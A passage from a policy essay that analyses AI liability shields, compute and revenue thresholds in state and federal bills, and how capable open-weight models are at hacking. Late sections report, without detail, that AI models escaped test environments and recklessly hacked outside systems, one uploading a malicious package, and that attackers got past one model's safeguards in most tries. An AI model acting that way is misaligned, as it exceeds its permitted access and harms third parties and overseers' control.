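The first version, from March 2025, required the attorney general to designate at least one of these bodies. Having a certificate for the model at the time of an injury was a complete defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct. So if a certified model had helped the criminal attack the food plants, C would have owed nothing, even if it had been reckless. This version set no compute or revenue threshold, so both A and D could have applied for a certificate.

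The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of that version, found many problems with it. The defense wasn't limited to developers. A company could buy a certified system for its driverless cars, notice serious safety problems, put the cars on the road anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed. Such a company would be better off not looking for problems, because then nobody could show it had meant any harm. The certifying bodies would compete for customers, which would give them a reason to lower their standards. They would also audit their own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifying body.

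McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The presumption would add almost no protection. A court could set it aside once it found admissible evidence against it, and a plaintiff without such evidence would lose anyway, because plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness.

Even that version stalled in committee in May 2025, according to BillTrack50. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* shows a revived bill passing the Senate in January 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows a 67 to 6 Assembly vote in August. The governor signed it on September 9.

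The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) no longer contains the shield. It requires a state agency to work out by January 1, 2028, how to designate "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts already treat compliance with safety standards in much the same way. Failure to meet a standard can't establish liability by itself either, which should reassure small developers that can't afford an audit. Auditors may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result.

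Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was a fellow at Fathom, had worked out a fuller version of the bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Certified developers would not be liable in tort when other people misused their models. They would lose this protection if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could also revoke it.

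The shield covers only misuse. Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably pay if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people. A certified C would therefore be protected in the first version of the food-plant case, where a criminal chose the target, but not in the second, where C's model attacks the plants without being asked.

Ball also addresses the concern that certifiers will be lax. If the commission revoked a private body's license for negligence, every developer that body had certified would immediately lose its liability protection. A cautious developer would therefore avoid a body with a reputation for leniency. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a license if doing so exposed half the industry to lawsuits.

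Small developers could join Ball's scheme, and he suggests that start-ups selling AI agents might have their own certifying body, with separate standards for open-weight models. He doesn't estimate the cost, but a yearly audit of C would presumably cost about as much as the $150,000 test that C skipped. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a voluntary pilot of verification organizations in May 2026, according to Transformer, but no state has enacted Ball's whole scheme.

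### Protection in return for disclosure

Like SB 3444, the federal RISE Act requires documents rather than an audit. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional shield with a transparency mandate.

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) proposes a much narrower shield than Illinois's. A developer would be immune from civil liability only for errors its product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or an engineer, uses it to serve a client. Suppose the owner of the food plants hired a licensed engineer, who used C's model to check the control systems, and the model wrongly reported that they were secure. If C had met the shield's conditions, the owner could sue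 the engineer but not C. The criminal who attacked the plants was not serving a client, so the shield wouldn't cover that case. It wouldn't cover the chatbot cases either.

The conditions are more demanding than those in SB 3444. Before release, the developer must publish a model card and a "model specification", which includes the model's hidden instructions and the guidance given to the people who rated its answers in training. It must also tell professionals about the product's known limits. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. When it releases a new version or discovers a serious new kind of failure, it has 30 days to update the documents. If it misses the deadline and the omission causes an injury, it loses the immunity. The immunity also does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

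The 30-day rule reduces the incentive not to investigate, because a developer that finds a fault can disclose it and stay protected. It has less effect on a developer that never looks for faults, because the 30 days start only when the developer discovers one, and it has nothing to update until then.

The bill applies to anyone who creates, modifies or sells an AI product, whatever their size. C and D could write most of the documents themselves. The only requirement that might be expensive is that the model card be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". That would be a high standard if a court compared D with A.

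Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that predictable rules would encourage safer development and that professionals should stand behind the advice they give. Her bill, the RISE Act, "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", she said in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). The bill has not moved beyond the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

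### The same line, with the opposite effect

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for legislatures to copy. Its thresholds closely resemble those of SB 3444. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill would cover general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and it would apply to harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Unlike SB 3444, which would have excused careless developers, it would make developers pay for such harms even if they had taken care to prevent them.

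The institute argues that frontier development resembles blasting or storing explosives, for which courts already impose strict liability, and that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. The bill would leave negligence claims in place for everyone. D would still owe reasonable care, and A would owe reasonable care plus compensation for any catastrophe its model caused. A developer that published its weights would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions of the model.

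The institute's summary lists start-ups among those that would not be liable, but it mentions no revenue test, and B trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. B would therefore seem to be strictly liable for a disaster that could cost thousands of times its annual revenue.

Strict liability would solve the problem of proof, but it may not improve incentives for the largest disasters. In Ramakrishnan's $200 billion example, better precautions saved the developer twice as much under negligence as under strict liability. Keeping negligence claims alongside strict liability would not restore the larger saving, because a careful developer would still pay under the strict rule.

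| Proposal | Condition | Protection | Could a small developer qualify at reasonable cost? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | A model above 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute, plus two published documents | No liability for critical harms unless intentional or reckless | B could, cheaply. D could not at any price | No vote; back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
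| California SB 813, first version | Certification by a private body | Complete defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Open to all sizes; cost unknown | Abandoned in 2025 |
| California SB 813, as enacted | An audit under an identified standard | The audit counts as evidence, but isn't conclusive | Open to all sizes, at market rates | Signed September 2026; scheme due by January 2028 |
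| Ball's proposal | Certification and a yearly audit | No tort liability for misuse by others, with exceptions such as recklessness and gross negligence | Probably, through a body for start-ups; cost unknown | Not enacted |
| RISE Act | Published and updated documents | No liability for errors in professional use, unless reckless or willful | Yes, in most cases | In a Senate committee |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | None | None; adds strict liability for frontier developers | Not applicable | Model text |

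### What a shield buys, and who pays for it

Much of the case for shields is that tort liability is hard to predict. Ball points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few precedents, and that juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns found that they couldn't afford liability insurance, or couldn't get it at all. Ball thinks one bad ruling could set the American AI industry back by many months while it competes with China's.

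A shield wouldn't remove all of this uncertainty. Three of the shields above have an exception for recklessness, and whether a developer was reckless is also a question for a jury. After a catastrophe, the victims' families would plead recklessness, and A would still face years of litigation, though it would be more likely to win.

Ball also compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If someone uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company, because otherwise the provider of a technology with so many uses would be liable for everybody's crimes. He also imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring that gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks from it, and asks whether the spring's owner should be liable forever for everything people do with their intelligence.

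That would be a serious problem under strict liability, but it is a smaller one under negligence, because foreseeing a crime isn't enough to make a developer liable. The victim also has to show that the developer skipped a reasonable precaution, and the owner of the spring may not have had one available. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries he mentions are among the most heavily regulated in the country. That supports his own proposal, in which developers accept yearly audits, much better than it supports SB 3444.

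He is more persuasive on open-weight models. A developer can always protect a closed model better than an open one, so he expects juries to find nearly every open release careless. The Hand formula shouldn't lead to that result, because the burden includes the benefits the public would lose if the weights stayed private. But a jury facing an injured worker may not give those benefits much weight.

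The plainest objection to a shield is that victims would bear the losses. Ball estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in tort cases, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration, while a federal program for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% to them. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but none of the seven parts of his proposal creates one. Without a fund, victims of misuse would receive nothing, rather than half, unless they could recover from the criminal.

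Shields may also encourage developers to comply only on paper. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which a developer does what the certificate requires and has little reason to look for new dangers afterwards. Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, made a related point against SB 813. A developer that meets a certifier's good standards can already tell the jury so, which means a shield makes the most difference when the standards are bad. This is probably the best argument against the first version of SB 813, and the enacted version largely reflects it.

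The strongest practical reason for some kind of shield is still the one Ramakrishnan identified, that a test report can become the victim's best evidence. A narrower rule could address this problem without granting immunity. For example, a legislature could stop plaintiffs from using a published safety test to prove that a developer deserves punitive damages, without changing the rules for ordinary compensation.

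### A shield for small developers alone

None of these proposals limits its protection to small developers, and SB 3444 would have covered only large ones. Ball comes closest by suggesting a separate certifying body for start-ups, but his shield would be the same for everyone.

Someone defending a small-developer shield could first point out that victims would lose little. C has only $2 million to pay for $200 million in damage, so immunity would cost the plant owner and the workers one cent per dollar of damage. A legislature might then offer the shield as a reward to any small developer that paid for the $150,000 test.

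C would probably turn this down. On the earlier figures, an untested C can expect to lose at most $20,000 to such a lawsuit, so the shield is worth no more than that to C.

If the company's owners value it at $100 million, the shield is worth up to $1 million to them, and they would pay for the test. The offer would therefore persuade promising start-ups to test, but not companies that are nearly broke, which ordinary liability also deters least.

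A shield might work for D. If D's five members never formed a company, they could lose their own savings to a judgment. Suppose they have $1 million between them and face the same 1% risk. A shield would then be worth up to $10,000 to them, more than the $3,000 cost of the specialist's check for dangerous viruses.

Legal fees are a better reason to treat small developers differently. A can afford to defend a weak claim for years, but C could spend its whole $2 million defending a case it would eventually have won. A shield that let a judge dismiss such a claim early would be worth more to C than to A. The shield would need a rule on affiliates like the one in the three acts. Otherwise A could move its most dangerous project into a new company with no revenue.

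A cap on damages may be easier to defend than immunity. Suppose a state limited C's liability to $10 million, on condition that C bought insurance for that amount. C would know the most it could owe, and the plant owner and the workers would recover 5 percent of their losses instead of 1 percent.

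## Finding which dangerous models fall below the thresholds

C and D are invented, but real developers are in much the same position. A model can fall outside the acts because it took too little compute to train, it is too specialised to be a foundation model, or its developer built it by modifying someone else's. A developer with a lot of capital but little revenue is exempt only from the heavier duties.

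How much this matters depends on what these models can do, and on whether the people they hurt would have anyone worth suing.

### How many models are above the compute threshold

The first known model above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 operations. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI had too little information to give a number for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

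The total has almost certainly grown since then. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. The projection covers only notable models and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. There are fewer developers than models, because the big companies each train several.

So the acts will reach more developers over time even if nobody amends them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it has estimated, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, only five times the threshold.

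### Four developers outside some or all of the duties

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 as an open-weight model. K2 is a general-purpose model, so only its low training compute keeps it outside the acts. It uses 32 billion parameters on each token, and its main training run covered 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). The usual formula gives

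6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is 3% of the threshold, and would cost about $4 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. It excludes reinforcement learning, which would have had to use more than 30 times as much compute as the main run to push the total over the threshold.

It is harder to tell whether K2's successor, Kimi K3, falls below the threshold. The model, from July 2026, uses 104 billion parameters on each token, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Its main training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as K2's run used. That seems unlikely, but Moonshot's later training of the model also counts toward the total.

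The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released the biological model Evo 2 in February 2025. The model has 40 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. The same formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly D's figure. Like D's model, Evo 2 probably isn't a foundation model, but its low compute would exclude it anyway. Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 and found no publicly disclosed biology model above even 10^25 operations.

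Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, is a real version of C. By March 2026 it had built a coding model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to Digital Applied (2026), Lee Robinson wrote that about a quarter of the compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. If K2.5 took twice as much compute as K2, the finished model took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, of which Cursor used 1.8 × 10^25. Both numbers are well below the threshold, so it doesn't matter to Cursor how a court would read the definition of a frontier developer, which is C's main worry. Cursor's revenue, which had reportedly reached a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, doesn't matter either.

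A developer can have far more capital than revenue. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, had $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By July 2026 the stock market valued the company at $65 billion. Because of its low revenue, Z.ai would owe only the short transparency report and the other basic duties if one of its models passed 10^26 operations.

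Z.ai might not stay below the revenue threshold for long. CAISI notes that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would reach $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, so Z.ai could first become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029. Until then, it could train models as big as it could afford without publishing a safety framework.

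### Hacking ability below the threshold

The best evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from tests of open-weight models' hacking skills. These tests are an imperfect guide to the models the statutes don't cover, since an open-weight model can exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations and many closed models don't. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the open-weight models best at hacking in 2026, may be above the threshold. But Epoch AI's highest estimate for one of Z.ai's earlier models was 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the company would have had to use nearly three times as much compute to reach the threshold.

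The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models' hacking skills since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, does about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also runs longer tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been 6 to 10 months.

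These simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. AISI also tested fewer networks than short tasks and treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

Other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October 2026. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January across all kinds of ability. The real gap may be wider if developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch AI's four months closer to eight.

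Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, at first for selected partners, and later published the weights. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In a separate experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws whose fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

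The safeguards on these models do little to offset this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open-weight models. But CAISI, which has no such interest, found that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop attacks in CAISI's hacking tests, although it did refuse most openly malicious requests.

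On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to hacking software that anyone can get, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell illicit access to other companies' models, so closed models contributed too. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC wrote that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

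Price is a large part of the appeal. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese open-weight model. An attacker may prefer DeepSeek V4-Pro because about 70 runs with it cost as much as one with Claude Opus 4.5.

Open-weight models also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models, but their safeguards interfered. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

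### Biological ability below the threshold

The evidence on biology is thinner. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked in the laboratory. They can't infect people, and as a precaution the institute had excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. The result is still fairly striking because the models are so far below the statutory thresholds.

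General-purpose models raise a different worry, that they might advise someone who lacks expertise. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so the result is better evidence of GLM-5.2's safeguards than of its ability to help make a weapon.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. A six-month lag in hacking doesn't imply a six-month lag in biology, and the two dangers are not equally well established.

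### Why training compute predicts less than it used to

When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, developers improved models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text, and compute measured both. Several other methods have since become important, and the acts measure some of them badly or not at all.

One way is to let the model do more work when someone uses it. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, try several approaches and check the results before it answers. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at first succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the length of task it could complete half the time rose to 10.5 hours.

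Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10 million tokens therefore take

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 2 × 10^18

That is a fifty-millionth of the threshold, and it wouldn't count anyway, because the acts count only the computation used in training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a developer might get the ability of a model trained with 10^26 operations from one trained with 10^24, if the smaller model did enough computation when used. Software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act on its own has a similar effect.

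The acts do count reinforcement learning, but an operation spent on it can improve a particular skill much more than an operation spent training on general text. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the training after the main run, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and try similar post-training without paying for the main run.

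Distillation loosens the link further, since the acts don't clearly count the larger model's compute. Suppose A uses its frontier model to write 5 trillion tokens of worked answers, and then trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on them. Training the new model takes

6 × (20 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23

or 0.6% of the threshold. The new model won't match its teacher at everything, but it may come close on the tasks that the answers cover.

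Developers also find better algorithms. Moonshot estimates that changes to Kimi K3's design and training gave it about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency, according to Hyperstack. K3's methods could therefore achieve with roughly 4 × 10^25 operations what K2's would have needed 10^26 to do. As a result, more capable models fall below a fixed threshold every year. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models in the world within a year.

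Training compute is still a good indicator of capability at the frontier, although Ansari is right that compute alone no longer determines it. Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores for models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be impossible if compute and scores were unrelated. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, whose scores suggested 4.6 times as much compute as it had used. Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen for models that need a closer look.

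### The largest models still get there first

Every estimate above puts the open-weight models behind. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on one test of building attacks against Chrome's software, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 did worse than its reputation suggested when the British and American institutes tested it in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

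The biggest advances have also come from companies that the acts plainly cover. AISI describes the improvement from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it has seen. In December, two models solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and hacked into outside systems (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covers four cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package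 to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, which CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

These incidents are good evidence that the most capable models deserve the closest attention, but weaker evidence that smaller ones don't, because companies with large testing programmes have more chances to discover such behaviour and more journalists watching them. Independent researchers also reported that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment.

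Covered companies might not have had to report these break-ins under the California act, since nobody appears to have died or been hurt.

The evidence suggests that a compute threshold covers the first model with a dangerous ability, and that open-weight models have the same ability four to eight months later. Defenders can use that interval. Fasano and colleagues write that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had a comparable model. Once the interval ends, the original developer's published framework still describes how that developer manages the danger, but an attacker can use somebody else's model.

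### Whom a victim could sue

Negligence law covers all of these developers. But a lawsuit is worth bringing only if the victim knows who made the model, the developer has enough money to pay, and an American court has jurisdiction over the developer.

| Why the developer escapes | Example | Could a victim identify it? | Could it pay? | Could an American court reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little compute | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Only with evidence that the criminal used K2 | Perhaps, for ordinary damage | Doubtful |
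| Model too specialised | Arc Institute, Evo 2 | With difficulty, since a virus needn't show which model helped to design it | Perhaps, but not for a pandemic | Yes |
| Modified someone else's model | Cursor | More easily, if Cursor ran the model itself and kept records | Probably, for ordinary damage | Yes |
| Modified someone else's model | An anonymous person who uploads a new version | Probably not | Probably not | Only if somebody finds them |
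| Capital but little revenue | Z.ai | Only with evidence that the criminal used its model | Probably, while investors support it | Doubtful |

Moonshot and Z.ai are hard to sue mostly because they are in China. An American court can hear a claim against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection with the place where the victim sues. Selling a service to people in California may be enough, but posting free weights on a website might not be. A victim who wins may still struggle to collect, because the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. The victim would need to find the company's assets in America or persuade a court in China to help. An attorney general enforcing the acts would face some of the same problems, since a penalty also has to be collected.

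An American company in B's position would be a much better defendant, because a start-up with little revenue may still have billions of dollars from investors and a valuable business to lose. Negligence law comes closer to filling the gap left by the statutes for this group than for the other three, though that may change once the start-up has spent the money on chips.

Anonymous modifiers are at the other extreme. If one of them retrains GLM-5.3 and a criminal uses the result to attack a hospital, the victims will probably seek compensation from Z.ai. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model. The victims could cite this as proof that Z.ai foresaw the danger, while Z.ai would blame the modifier.

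But a victim may do better to sue someone other than an AI developer. If the NCSC is right that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, some of the organisations they break into have neglected ordinary precautions. A patient injured because a hospital left a known flaw unrepaired for months can sue the hospital, which is easy to find and usually insured. That gives hospitals a reason to fix their software, but it doesn't make a model's developer more careful.

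## Testing the reasons for limiting duties to the largest developers

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on fewer developers than SB 1047's would have. Most of the arguments about size limits came up between the veto and the signing.

### A statutory duty of care for the largest models

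State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It passed the Senate in May and the Assembly on August 28 (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The Assembly vote was 49 to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). Elon Musk supported the bill, while California congresswoman Nancy Pelosi thought it would harm innovation.

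*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) covers a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covers a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Coverage doesn't depend on revenue, so B would have had the same duties as A.

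At the chip prices assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so any developer that met the compute test would have met the cost test too. But if the price halved, 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, and a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 before the bill applied to it. A state agency could have adjusted the compute figure but not the dollar figure, according to Inside Global Tech.

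The fine-tuning rule could have applied to developers with little money. If C had spent $42 million adding 3 × 10^25 operations to B's model, it would have had every duty in the bill and $2 million left. If C had added only 2 × 10^25 operations, B would have had to take reasonable care that C's version didn't cause a disaster.

A covered developer had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" (roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage). Before it started training a model, it needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year.

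The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation hurt someone or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a later violation. For B, which spent $280 million, the maximum would be $28 million at first and $84 million for a later violation, more than twice its annual revenue. Under SB 53, the state can't fine B.

*Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, pointed out that reasonable care is already the default standard in the common law. The bill mainly added enforcement by letting the attorney general act before anyone was hurt. It also listed evidence for a court to weigh, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of "developers of comparably powerful models". Much as in negligence law, a developer's wealth doesn't affect that comparison, which depends on what the model can do.

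SB 1047 also contained the savings clause that SB 53 later repeated. If the bill had become law and C had argued that only large developers now owed reasonable care, the plant owner could have cited that clause in response.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

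Newsom's prediction about small models has held up fairly well for hacking, where open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, but it is less convincing as a reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to cover them as well, and the veto left developers of every size without a frontier AI statute for another fifteen months. His worry about false security would matter more if people had thought the bill covered every dangerous model, but he offered no evidence that they did.

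He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. That objection points toward regulating how people use AI. Thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that a state has no good way to enforce restrictions on use once somebody has built an unsafe system.

Rules on use can also burden far more businesses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, for example, required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

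### What the governor's experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and policy experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions in June 2025. Its main principle for thresholds is that they should match the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can use revenue or the number of employees. One that wants to discourage misuse of dangerous abilities should use test results, and one that fears large-scale disruption should use the number of users.

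They add that a developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, whereas test results come only once the model exists, too late for duties that apply during training. Outsiders also need some way to check who is covered. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them, and the report warns that such rules can fail because so few companies comply. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since a developer calculates its own compute total.

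The report says training compute shouldn't be used alone and works best as an easy-to-apply first filter. It is more critical of general measures of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models, and a threshold based on size alone could cover a large established company that is only experimenting with AI.

SB 53 avoids the second problem because its revenue threshold applies only to developers that have already crossed its compute threshold. It still has the first problem, because a small company with a powerful model is exempt from most of the duties even if it crosses the compute threshold.

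### From no revenue line to $500 million

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 had a compute threshold but no revenue threshold. That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid burdening start-ups. It took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had just published. By September, amendments had raised the threshold to $500 million, and the committee listed this among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

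Neither of the committee's analyses offers evidence that developers become more dangerous at $100 million or at $500 million. The higher figure looks like the result of bargaining. The September changes did give smaller frontier developers some duties again, so the effect on B wasn't all in one direction:

| Version | A, $5 billion in revenue | A frontier developer with $300 million | B, $40 million |
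|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| SB 53 with the $100 million line | All duties | All duties | None |
| SB 53 with the $500 million line | All duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |

Raising the threshold didn't address the opponents' main complaint about coverage. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size", citing DeepSeek and the governor's own experts. The point about risk is reasonable, even though large companies have a commercial reason to want their smaller rivals covered. Anthropic defended the exemption for smaller companies, writing that they were less likely to develop powerful models.

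Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025) reports that some critics of SB 1047, including Dean Ball, praised SB 53 as more balanced. OpenAI, Google and Meta had lobbied against it.

The new law didn't address Newsom's point about smaller models, and the amendments removed two provisions that partly did. In the early July version of the bill, a covered developer's duties applied to all its foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations. The attorney general also had to propose a plan to the legislature if developers behind the frontier were found to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. By September, the duties covered only models above that threshold, and the Department of Technology had to recommend new definitions.

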